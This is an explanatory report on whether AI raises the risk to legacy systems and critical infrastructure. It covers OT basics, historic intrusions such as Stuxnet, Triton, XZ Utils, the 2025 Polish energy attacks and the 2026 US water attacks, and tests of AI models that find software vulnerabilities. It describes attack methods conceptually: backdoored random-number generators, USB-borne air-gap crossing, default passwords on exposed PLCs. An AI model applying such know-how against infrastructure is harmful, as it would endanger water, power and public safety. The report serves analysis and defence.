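# AI and the exploitation of legacy systems and exposed critical infrastructure

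## Old systems, critical infrastructure and the claim about AI

Critical infrastructure means the systems a country cannot do without for long, such as the power grid, water works, railways, hospitals and government offices. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives the US legal definition, which dates from 2001 and covers systems so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact on security, national economic security, national public health or safety". CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sorts them into 16 groups in its list *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*. Private companies own and run many of these systems, which depend on one another. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how a large generating unit can drop off the network if a grid operator loses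 the microwave links that carry its control signals. The resulting blackout can stop refineries, pipelines and water treatment.

Much critical infrastructure runs on legacy systems, meaning hardware or software still in use after its maker stopped supporting it, or too old to update without great expense. In 2026 AI developers, and then US government agencies, warned that attackers could use AI models to find and exploit weaknesses in such systems. Whether the warning holds for a given water plant depends a good deal on how its computers work and who maintains them.

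### Computers that run pumps

Information technology (IT) handles data, such as email, bills and patient records. Operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical processes. An IT department worries mostly about the theft or corruption of data, and it can usually restart a faulty server. In OT, the first priority is human safety and the second is keeping the process running, so a restart may be unacceptable because the process cannot stop.

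An ordinary water plant in a small town, invented for this example, has one pump that lifts water from a well into a tank, another that doses chlorine, and a sensor that measures the water level in the tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, connects the sensor to the pumps. The operator watches the plant on a screen in the control room. The billing office down the corridor has ordinary PCs.

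The PLC repeats one short cycle while it has power. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI on real controllers, describes the cycle as input, compute, output. The PLC reads the tank level, compares it with the operator's settings using a program that an engineer loaded years ago, and sends a command to the pump. The water then rises or falls, and the next cycle starts from the new level.

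An intruder who gets a command accepted has therefore not yet done any harm. If the intruder switches the pump off, the PLC may switch it back on in the next cycle, because the program recalculates the command from the tank level. The intruder may also have changed a value the program never uses. Zhou and colleagues point out that security tests can misjudge the physical risk if they stop once a command is accepted.

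### Why the equipment stays old

NIST puts the working life of IT equipment at three to five years and OT equipment at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. A PLC that the town installed in 2014 would not be unusually old.

Before a town can update an old control system, the maker has to test the new software against the industrial process, and then the town has to test it again. Some systems also need a formal revalidation before they go back into service. The operator has to plan the outage days or weeks ahead. Often only one company can service the equipment, and it may withdraw support if the town adds another firm's security product without asking. If that company has closed or dropped the product line, nobody writes updates. Some devices lack the memory and computing power for modern protections such as encryption.

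The protocols that devices use to exchange messages are a separate difficulty. Engineers designed many of them for closed wiring on which every device could trust every other. Modbus, a very common protocol, has no authentication, so a PLC that uses it cannot check who sent a command. Secure versions of such protocols have existed since the early 2000s, and in February 2026 CISA published a study of why so few operators use them, based on interviews with operators in five sectors, including water, energy and transport. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (2026) reports that operators told CISA that upgrading a component could cost as much as the component itself. They also feared outages. Certain protection messages have to arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators doubted that older devices could check a digital signature in that time. Others worried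 that an expired certificate would block a safety message. The interviews do not show how often these problems occur, but people responsible for a town's water have reason to take them seriously.

For some devices, no upgrade exists. Siemens added encryption and authentication to its controller protocol in 2014, but *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) notes that the update does not work on the older S7-300 controllers. Those controllers remain open to anyone who can get a message to them.

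### Flaws, backdoors and bad settings

Writers on security often treat three kinds of weakness as one. NIST warns that gaps introduced into a network by accident "may represent backdoors". CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), a guide for buyers of OT, lists known software flaws and default passwords together as product weaknesses. A buyer may want such a list, but separating the kinds helps in judging what AI changes, because they have different remedies.

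| Weakness | What it is | In the water plant | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid | A malformed message makes the PLC run a stranger's code | A patch from the maker, or a new device |
| Backdoor | A hidden way in that a maker, a government or an attacker put there on purpose | The maker built a secret login into the PLC for its own technicians | Someone has to discover it; then new software or a new device |
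| Weak configuration | A setting that leaves a system open although its software has no flaw | The control-room screen still has its factory password and is reachable from the internet | The owner changes the setting |

A protocol without authentication fits none of the rows well. It works as its designers intended, so there is no error to patch, and the danger depends almost entirely on who can reach the device. In the water plant, a Modbus controller on an isolated network is a modest risk, but if it is connected to the internet, anyone in the world can send it commands without exploiting any flaw.

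### The air gap

Operators of old equipment have therefore relied on keeping outsiders away from it. The strictest method is an air gap, which means the network has no data link to the internet or any other network. People can then move data in or out only by hand, for instance on a USB stick.

The control engineer Eric Byres argued in a Communications of the ACM column in the early 2010s that air gaps hardly exist outside trivial devices and perhaps nuclear reactors. Control systems need a steady supply of outside files, such as a corrected program from a consultant, a software update or a new recipe from the laboratory. Without a network connection, people bring these files in on USB sticks or laptops, a route attackers have already used. Byres quoted Sean McGurk, a former US Department of Homeland Security official, whose teams had assessed hundreds of private companies and never found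 a control network separated from the company's office network. On average, they found 11 direct connections between the two. The figure is old, and a connection to the office network is not necessarily a connection to the internet, but it may give someone who breaks into a billing office computer a path to equipment such as pumps.

Other connections bypass the office network. A contractor can fit a cellular modem to service the pump station remotely, and CISA has warned that such modems may not appear in any inventory. Udinmwen (2026), in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*, reported that contractors may have connected most of the hundreds of exposed US water controllers without the utilities' knowledge. A manager who doesn't know about such a connection can say in good faith that the plant is isolated.

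The number of devices open in this way is uncertain. The scanning company Censys counted about 134,000 internet addresses with industrial control services in early 2026, up from 129,000 in 2024 (*2026 State of the Internet*, 2026). Rodda and Mavroudis, who searched another scanner's records for fifteen industrial protocols, found 68,243 devices. Some of the devices are decoys that researchers set up to study attackers, and others run the heating in office buildings, so neither figure is a count of power stations or water works. Some installations are also counted more than once. Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (2026) grouped a sample of 434 US addresses into 285 clusters of neighbouring ones, which suggests that raw counts overstate the number of installations by about half. Even if the true number is much lower than the raw counts, anyone with an internet connection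 can probably reach tens of thousands of industrial devices.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed message can take over the town's model of PLC. The flaw is a zero-day, meaning that the maker doesn't know about it or has had no time to fix it. If the researcher follows coordinated disclosure, she tells the maker first and the public later. The flaw receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and the maker may release a patch. Once published, the flaw is a known vulnerability, and attackers can read about it as easily as plant managers can.

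The town still has most of the work to do. Someone has to notice the announcement, work out that the plant owns this model, obtain the new software, test it, schedule an outage and perhaps pay a contractor to visit. Meanwhile, someone else may write an exploit, the code or procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. The exposure window is the time during which an exploit exists and the plant has neither patched nor shielded the PLC.

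The process can stall at any stage. At the last one, Rodda and Mavroudis found about 1,200 internet-facing Rockwell MicroLogix 1400 controllers that still had a flaw made public in January 2018, more than seven years earlier. They suspect that owners fear downtime and distrust updates, though they did not ask any owners. Manufacturers also contribute to delays. Rockwell had a fix for a later flaw in the same controller in July 2021, but in 2025 it still offered customers the vulnerable version for download, apparently without a warning.

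The repair of a flaw in the radio protocol for train brakes stalled much earlier. A witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) that a researcher named Smith had tried and failed to get the Association of American Railroads to act. The association announced a replacement only after Smith and CISA threatened to go public, and the new protocol will not arrive before 2027. An attacker would have to be within radio range of a train, so the flaw can't be exploited over the internet. Some flaws in other equipment have no repair on the way. The 42% in Udinmwen's headline is the share of flaws in US water equipment that have no fix.

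### Three claims in one

The claim that AI endangers legacy systems and critical infrastructure combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true. The first is that AI can find and exploit weaknesses in these systems (ability). The second is that it can get access to the systems that matter (reach). The third is that it finds and exploits weaknesses faster than people repair them (pace).

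For ordinary software, the evidence of ability is already strong. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement by the AI company Anthropic, reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and widely used to run firewalls, for 27 years. OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched it, so Anthropic's claim is not the only evidence for that find. PLCs are a different target, however. Dragos, an industrial security company, said when it joined the project in 2026 that engineers have built and tested most AI flaw-finding on IT. An attacker on OT also has to turn access into a lasting physical effect, which takes some understanding of equipment such as pumps and tanks.

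Whether an attacker can reach a system depends less on skill than on how the system is connected. Even an expert at reading code cannot send a message to a PLC that has no data link to the outside, but a beginner can get in through a forgotten modem. The hard cases are in between, where an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal by itself) would have to start in the billing office and move from there to the control network.

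AI can speed up both attackers and defenders. Anthropic argues that defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. That should shorten the time before a patch is available. It is harder to see how AI would shorten the wait for the next planned outage to install it, or replace a manufacturer that has gone out of business.

Expert attackers used to be scarce, and a small town's water plant was seldom worth their time. The worry, in its strongest form, is that if software can do much of an expert's work cheaply, attackers will no longer have to choose between targets, and small utilities will no longer be protected by being uninteresting. SC Media, in *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), reported that five US agencies had warned in August of attackers using AI to write exploit scripts for Siemens controllers. One security executive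 said the typical small utility being targeted has a single IT employee, who looks after everything from email to the PLCs.

Sceptics reply that attackers already had plenty of ways into infrastructure, and that trying a factory password does not take a frontier model. In its summary of Dragos's review of 2025, the training institute SANS stressed that intruders had relied on "long-standing architectural weaknesses" and on patient study of how plants work. When AI helped intruders at a Mexican water utility, it sped up known methods but produced no new industrial technique, and the attempt to enter the control network failed, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* (2026). On this view, the remedy is still to take the controllers off the internet and change the passwords, as it was ten years ago. Both sides expect the easy ways in to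 matter most, but they disagree about whether most of those went unused because skilled attackers were scarce.

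## Past attacks through backdoors, crossed air gaps and weak configurations

Attackers broke into infrastructure long before AI models could help them, so the published cases give some idea of how much skill such attacks took and how often they depended on a zero-day. The only reported use of AI in the attacks described here involved a file-destroying script in Poland in 2025.

### Backdoors

In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Firewalls filter the traffic between a network and the outside world, and companies and government agencies also used NetScreen devices to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry encrypted traffic over the public internet. In 2012 an intruder had replaced a single constant in ScreenOS, which made it possible to decrypt the VPN traffic. The intruder later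 added a secret master password that opened the firewalls to anyone who knew it.

The constant belonged to Dual EC, the method ScreenOS used to generate random numbers for its encryption keys. Dual EC keeps a secret number s and uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. In each round it calculates sQ, from which it derives its output, and sP, from which it derives the next secret. If whoever chose Q knows a number d such that P = dQ, they can reconstruct sQ from the output and multiply it by d to get sP. This gives them the next secret and every later random number, including those that become keys. Cryptographers had pointed this out in 2007. Juniper responded that it had picked its own Q and ran the output through a second generator, but when Stephen Checkoway and colleagues analyzed the code in 2016, they found that a programming error had kept the second generator from ever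 running.

Nobody has published what the intruder read. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that a group linked to the Chinese state had changed the constant. Juniper named no one when it announced the discovery, so the attribution is weak.

Someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool that most Linux systems include, after gaining the trust of its only maintainer. From late 2021 Jia Tan sent him useful improvements, while other accounts, probably invented, pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions containing the backdoor. On affected machines, the holder of a particular cryptographic key could have run commands without logging in. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long, traced the delay and published his findings on 29 March 2024.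 By then the two versions had reached test releases of several Linux distributions, but not the stable releases that most servers run. Nobody has reported a victim or established who Jia Tan was, though many researchers suspect a state because few others would spend more than two years on the preparation.

Since 1994, US law has required phone companies to build in a backdoor that lets police tap calls under a court order. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had got into the systems that handle these wiretaps. The FBI and CISA confirmed in November that the intruders had copied some information subject to court-ordered requests. The intruders had also stolen call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. US officials later counted at least nine phone and internet companies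 among the victims.

The intruders probably reached the wiretap systems from inside the networks rather than entering through them. In 2025, US and allied agencies said the group entered through routers with known vulnerabilities, and that they had not seen it use zero-days. The attribution to China is fairly firm, since many governments share it and the US has sanctioned a Chinese company over the intrusions, but China denies it.

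### Crossed air gaps

Stuxnet is still the clearest case of malware that crossed an air gap and broke machinery. A Belarusian security company discovered it in June 2010. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, whose control network had no internet connection. Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, and it could spread on USB sticks. Analysts at the security company Symantec traced the first infections to five organisations in Iran. The attackers had apparently infected companies with ties to the plant and relied on somebody to carry the worm inside, which is the weakness in air gaps that Eric Byres complained about.

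The worm used four zero-days in Windows to spread and to take control of computers. On each computer, it checked for the Siemens software that engineers use to program PLCs. If it found a controller with the right equipment attached, it changed the controller's program so that the centrifuges ran at damaging speeds, and it hid the change from engineers who inspected the program. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran's president admitted in November 2010 that malware had caused problems with some centrifuges. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*, like most accounts, attributes the worm to the US and Israel. The attribution comes from journalists who cited unnamed officials. Neither government has formally confirmed it, but few experts doubt it.

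Stuxnet's makers had to know which controllers and motor drives the plant used and how they were arranged. Stealing documents across an air gap requires much less knowledge of the target. The security company ESET reported in 2024 that a group called GoldenJackal had done so at a South Asian embassy in Belarus, from 2019, and at a European government organisation between 2022 and 2024. The group first infected a computer connected to the internet. When someone plugged a USB drive into it, malware copied itself onto the drive and disguised itself as a folder. When someone then plugged the drive into an isolated computer and clicked on the folder, the malware collected information and stored it on the drive. It sent the information out when the drive returned to the connected computer.

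ESET reported no zero-day, and the method works in any office where people move files by hand. The company could not say which country, if any, was behind the group. An earlier ESET review, from 2021, compared 17 sets of malware that attackers had built for air-gapped networks over 15 years, and all 17 used USB drives. An air gap still slows such intruders, because every instruction and stolen file has to wait until a person carries the drive across.

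### Weak configurations

On 7 May 2021 an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, found a ransom note on a computer. The DarkSide gang had encrypted part of the company's office network. The attackers had entered through a VPN account that was no longer in use but still active. The account required only a password, with no second factor such as a code from a phone, and investigators later found that password in a collection of leaked passwords.

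There is no sign that the DarkSide gang touched the equipment that runs the pipeline. Colonial shut the pipeline down because it didn't know how far the malware would spread, and restarted it on 12 May. Thousands of petrol stations ran out of fuel in the meantime, partly because of panic buying. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, of which the US Justice Department recovered roughly half, and lawsuits followed. The FBI blamed DarkSide for the attack within three days, and the gang more or less admitted it.

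In November 2023, attackers reached a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The device, a PLC made by the Israeli company Unitronics, was at a booster station, connected to the internet and still using its factory password. The attackers disabled the device, which regulated water pressure, but the drinking water stayed safe, according to Contractor's *Wave of Cyberattacks Targets Nation's Water Infrastructure*. They left an anti-Israel message on the screen, and staff ran the station by hand. In the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), seven US agencies report that the same campaign compromised at least 75 devices and that the attackers also replaced the controllers' valid programs with malicious ones. In Ireland, an attack on the same make of equipment left more than 150 households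 in County Mayo without water for two days.

The US government attributes the campaign to CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and sanctioned six Iranian officials in February 2024.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes most of this in detail, making it one of the best-documented cases of its kind.

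At every farm, the attackers got in through a FortiGate, a Fortinet device that served as firewall and VPN gateway. Its login was exposed to the internet and did not require a second factor. CERT Polska could not establish how the attackers got working accounts, because the attackers reset all the devices on the day of the attack, which erased most of the records. Companies in the industry often use the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password may have given them access to several farms. Some of the devices had also had serious unpatched flaws in the past, sometimes for long periods.

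Once inside, the attackers mostly logged in with factory passwords. They loaded corrupted software onto the controllers that connect a farm to the grid operator, or deleted the controllers' files, so that the devices could not start. Some of these controllers could check the digital signature on new software, but nobody had switched the check on, and a known vulnerability would have let an attacker bypass it anyway. The attackers also destroyed data on control-room computers that had the factory password. On a few computers with a different password, they tried to guess it, failed, and did no damage. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, in Manufacturing Business Technology, reports that CISA and the US Department of Energy told operators to change default passwords immediately and to make suppliers do the same.

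The farms kept producing electricity because the turbines did not rely on the wrecked controllers for minute-to-minute operation. The grid operator used those controllers to monitor and control each farm remotely. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had dropped out. At the larger heat and power plant, which serves almost half a million customers, intruders had been active on and off since the spring. When they launched a program to destroy files, it started on more than 100 machines before security software stopped it.

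The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, was hit harder, and the full story took months to emerge. Maintenance work was under way that morning, so when a steam turbine stopped, the staff assumed a contractor had made a mistake. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the stoppage to one of the wind farms. The farm had a cellular router on a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. The network had no opening to the public internet, but any device on it could contact any other. From the farm's router, the attackers found a controller at the heat plant that also had its factory password, and through it they reached the plant's control network.

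The attackers explored that network for a week over Christmas. Then they put three Siemens PLCs into stop mode and set passwords to lock out the staff. The turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Operators reset the controllers, reloaded their programs from backups and had the plant running again before customers lost heat or power. The reset also wiped the controllers' logs, which is one reason the investigation took more than three months.

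CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used a private mobile network in this way, and it believes that such permissive settings are common in other countries too. In July 2026 the FBI recommended private mobile networks to American water utilities as one way to isolate their equipment. These networks can help only if the network operator stops connected devices from communicating with each other and the plant treats the network as no safer than the internet.

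The 2025 cyberattack on Poland's power grid is attributed to Russia more firmly than to any one group. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and hijacked routers overlapped with those of a group called Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, while the destructive software only broadly resembled that of another group, Sandworm. ESET (with medium confidence) and Dragos blamed Sandworm, according to Wikipedia's article *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*. Western governments tie both groups to Russian intelligence services.

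CERT Polska judged that a language model had probably written most of the script that destroyed files at the manufacturing company. The script overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but it ran more slowly than if it had overwritten everything. The attackers at the energy sites used a different program.

### US water systems in 2026

American utilities had several warnings before the summer of 2026. From at least March, attackers affiliated with Iran connected to exposed PLCs from Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Siemens using the manufacturers' own programming software. They copied the controllers' programs, altered or deleted parts of them, and changed the figures on operators' screens. At one site, the FBI found a program that kept the plant running as usual but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Such changes also disabled shutdowns and alarms,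 so equipment could become dangerous without anyone noticing. A PLC may cancel a single false command on its next cycle, as in the water plant with its tank and pump, but this offers no protection once an attacker has rewritten the program.

The agencies renewed their warning on 22 July. Four days later, attacks began on more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. According to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026), Braham's water plant went offline and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible. Plymouth lost the cellular links to two water towers and several sewage pumping stations but continued operating manually. Maple Plain declared a local emergency. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) describes a plant that was offline for a few hours, which appears to be Braham's.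 By 28 July, the state's IT agency knew of no community still asking residents to change how they used drinking water.

By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported the same kind of attack to the FBI, which described the method in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers found Rockwell MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers on the internet, changed their network addresses and set new passwords, so the owners could no longer monitor or control them. Rodda and Mavroudis had earlier found large numbers of exposed 1400s with a flaw from 2018, but the FBI does not mention that anyone exploited a flaw.

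The harm depended on what the PLC did. Utilities lost only a reading if it just reported a tank level, but when it ran pumps, some places lost pressure and others flooded. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. CISA reported that some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water, and that some ran equipment by hand for a sustained period. No report mentions anyone falling ill.

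SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* reported that CISA later counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers had targeted that month. Typically, the system had a PLC wired directly to a cellular modem. The US has about 152,000 public water systems, so fewer than one in a thousand were in this count. But the attacks came within weeks, and little about them appears difficult.

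*How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026), by a scholar of cyber conflict, explains that many utilities have small staffs and use the modems so that one employee can watch a distant pump without driving there. The contractors who install these connections tend to use similar setups for different customers. The FBI noticed such similarities at several victims and warned that an attacker who gets into one customer's equipment may be able to get into the next customer's the same way, much as shared passwords may have helped in Poland. Attackers could therefore already hit many small targets with little effort, which is the change people now fear AI will bring.

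Federal agencies have blamed Iran for the campaign that began in March, but they have not officially said who was behind the July wave. President Trump said on 31 July that he did not believe Iran was involved and blamed Minnesota, according to Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026). Two groups linked to Iran later claimed the Minnesota attack, though such groups gain from claiming attacks whether or not they carried them out. By November, US officials and outside experts believed Iranian hackers were responsible, according to NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties to as many as 50* (2026). In December, Gulf News' *From FBI chief to US jails* still described Iranian involvement as suspected. Iran is the most likely culprit, but the public evidence consists mostly of similar targets and methods.

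### Flaws that already had a patch

The two most expensive attacks of 2017 used the same stolen exploit. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had written it for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, appeared on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It spread to well over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found a way to switch it off. In England it disrupted at least a third of the health service's regional trusts, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported at the time, and nobody had installed the free patch on them, though people often describe WannaCry as a disaster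 of outdated software. The US and Britain attributed the worm to North Korea, and the US later charged a North Korean programmer.

NotPetya followed on 27 June, after owners had had another six weeks to patch. The attackers had broken into the maker of a Ukrainian tax program and hidden a backdoor in the program's updates, which Ukrainian companies and foreign ones with offices in Ukraine installed. Inside each network, the malware spread with the NSA exploit and with passwords it collected from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could be enough to bring down patched ones. It was disguised as ransomware but built to destroy. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and ports it ran came to a standstill. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at around $10 billion. The US and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and in 2020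 the US charged six of its officers.

Neither attack was aimed at industrial controllers. Hospitals and ports stopped because they could not work without ordinary office computers.

NPR reported in November 2026 that US intelligence indicated intruders had compromised as many as 50 commercial ships. They used known vulnerabilities in FortiGate devices, then moved from the ships' office systems to the networks that control physical equipment. A US official said the intruders could have affected steering and propulsion, but gave no example of them doing so. Investigators suspect Iran but have not confirmed its involvement.

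### Triton and the safety system

Dangerous industrial plants have a second set of controllers in addition to the ones that run the process. This safety system shuts the plant down if it detects conditions such as excessive pressure. An attacker who disables it removes the last automatic protection against an explosion or a gas leak.

In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They had worked their way from the office network to the computer engineers used to program the controllers, which were Triconex models from Schneider Electric. Their malware, called Triton, used a zero-day in the controllers' software to hide code in their memory. This code could have kept the safety system from acting in an emergency. In August the controllers detected a fault, apparently caused by a mistake in the attackers' code, and shut the plant down safely. The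 shutdown led investigators to the malware. Nobody was hurt. Only the attackers know for certain whether they meant to cause an accident or just wanted the ability to cause one.

Even this attack depended on a weak setting. Each Triconex controller has a physical key switch, and somebody had left it in the position that allows reprogramming. In July 2026 the FBI was still asking water utilities to turn the equivalent switch on their PLCs to the position that blocks changes.

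The US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute over Triton in 2020, and prosecutors later charged one of its employees. The security company FireEye had already linked the institute to Triton in 2018 from technical traces, so the attribution is fairly strong.

### Oldsmar

In February 2021 a Florida sheriff announced that a hacker had taken over an operator's screen at the water plant in Oldsmar. The intruder had supposedly raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that makes water less acidic, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change and immediately reversed it. News outlets around the world reported the incident as a near-poisoning of the town.

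Two years later Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident, said an employee had probably caused the change by accident. The FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. This does not prove there was no hacker, but Oldsmar should not count as a known attack. Contractor still described it as one in 2026, without mentioning the doubts.

The staff of the smaller Polish heat plant made the opposite mistake and took sabotage for a contractor's error. They reported the stoppage for information only, but CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it knew what else had happened that day. Sabotage may also have caused other unexplained stoppages that nobody investigated.

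### How often a simple weakness was enough

The table below lists thirteen of these cases, omitting Oldsmar. Only Stuxnet and Triton certainly used a zero-day. In seven others, as far as investigators could tell, the attackers got in through a poorly protected login, an exposed device or a flaw that already had a patch. In the remaining four, they needed a planted backdoor or a USB drive.

Causing a particular kind of damage was much harder than getting in. An attacker can lock the owner out of a pump controller without knowing what the pump does, but a crew with hand tools can often contain the resulting nuisance. To break centrifuges or disarm a safety system, the attackers had to study one plant for a long time. The rewritten programs that the FBI found in 2026 fall between these two levels of difficulty. Entry was already easy in many of these cases, so AI would matter more if it gave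 attackers the engineering knowledge as well as easier access.

The timing of the attacks on American water systems partly supports the sceptics, because it suggests that attackers may have lacked motive more than skill. Tens of thousands of industrial devices were exposed for years, and attackers left nearly all of them alone. The agencies that warned about the Iranian campaign in 2026 think it escalated because of the hostilities between Iran, the US and Israel.

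These proportions don't estimate how attacks in general happen, because the cases are famous ones and include only attacks that were detected and published. An operator notices within minutes that his password no longer works, but Juniper took three years to notice the change to its random numbers. Quiet intrusions with zero-days therefore probably make up a larger share of all attacks than of the cases in the table. Attackers who wipe the logs, as in Poland, also make it hard to rule out an unknown flaw. Failed attacks seldom become public, so the cases can't be used to estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed. The skill ratings are rough judgements about the attackers themselves and don't include the work of whoever first wrote a stolen exploit.

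| Case | Weakness used | Skill needed | Zero-day needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper ScreenOS, found 2015 | Backdoor in a random-number generator | Very high | Unknown how the intruder got into Juniper |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Backdoor planted by a trusted contributor | High, with years of patience | No |
| Salt Typhoon, reported 2024 | Known vulnerabilities, then lawful wiretap systems | High | None seen |
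| Stuxnet, found 2010 | Air gap crossed by USB stick | Very high | Yes, four |
| GoldenJackal, 2019–2024 | Air gap crossed by USB drive | Moderate to high | None reported |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Unused VPN account without a second factor | Low to enter, moderate afterwards | No |
| Aliquippa, 2023 | Factory password on an exposed PLC | Low | No |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Exposed VPN logins, factory passwords | Low to moderate at the farms, high at the second heat plant | None found, but logs are incomplete |
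| US water systems, 2026 | PLCs exposed to the internet | Low for lockouts, higher for rewritten programs | None reported |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Unpatched flaw | Moderate, with a stolen exploit | No |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Backdoor in a software update, unpatched flaw, stolen passwords | High | No |
| Commercial ships, 2026 | Unpatched flaws in firewalls | Moderate | No |
| Triton, 2017 | Safety controllers left open to reprogramming | Very high | Yes |

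## Tests of AI on software and company networks

Researchers have tested AI models on vulnerabilities, weak configurations and planted backdoors, and on whole simulated company networks. The models have done best at finding vulnerabilities in source code, which is the task researchers have given them most often.

### Two ways to search code

Before language models, fuzzing was the main automatic way to find software vulnerabilities. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. A crash often means the program has read or written memory it shouldn't, and an attacker can sometimes use such an error to take control of the machine. Zou (2026), in *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, notes that Google's OSS-Fuzz service helped find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects between 2016 and August 2023.

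A fuzzer misses a flaw if its inputs never reach the faulty code. It also tends to miss flaws that don't cause a crash, such as one that lets a customer see another customer's files. Serious vulnerabilities have survived in projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for years, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*.

An AI agent works more like a human reviewer. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, gave Anthropic's model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability, and left it to work. The model reads the code, guesses where a mistake might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It then refines the guess or drops it. If it finds a flaw, it writes a report that includes a way to trigger it, so that someone else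 can repeat the test.

For large programs, the researchers first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. A file that only defines fixed values would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet would get a 5. Separate agents then took one file each, starting with the highest ratings. Assigning different files made it less likely that hundreds of agents would report the same bug. A final agent read the reports and discarded trivial ones.

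### What the searches found in old code

The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD combined two mistakes. The code failed to check one of the numbers in an incoming message, which did no harm by itself. It also compared numbers in a way that gives the wrong answer when they are implausibly far apart. Together, the mistakes let anyone who could connect to the machine crash it. Carlini and colleagues ran their agents on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of less than $20,000, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

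FFmpeg, a free library that many video services rely on, contained a 16-year-old flaw. Fuzzers had tested FFmpeg as thoroughly as almost any program, but they missed the flaw because it only matters when a counter reaches a value that no normal video comes near. Despite the flaw's age, Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a working exploit from it.

A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was much worse because it let a stranger on the network take full control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit for it without help. A critic excerpted on the news aggregator Feedbagel objects that the flaw was known before Mythos, and that FreeBSD's advisory credits "Claude" without saying which version. If the critic is right, the case is weaker evidence of a sudden jump in ability, though an AI model still gets credit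 for finding the flaw.

AISLE, a start-up, has had results similar to Anthropic's. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on, released fixes for 12 vulnerabilities. AISLE had found all 12 with its AI system. At least one dated from the 1990s. The maintainers rated one as high severity and most as low. They decide what counts as a vulnerability in OpenSSL, so the result does not depend on AISLE's own judgement.

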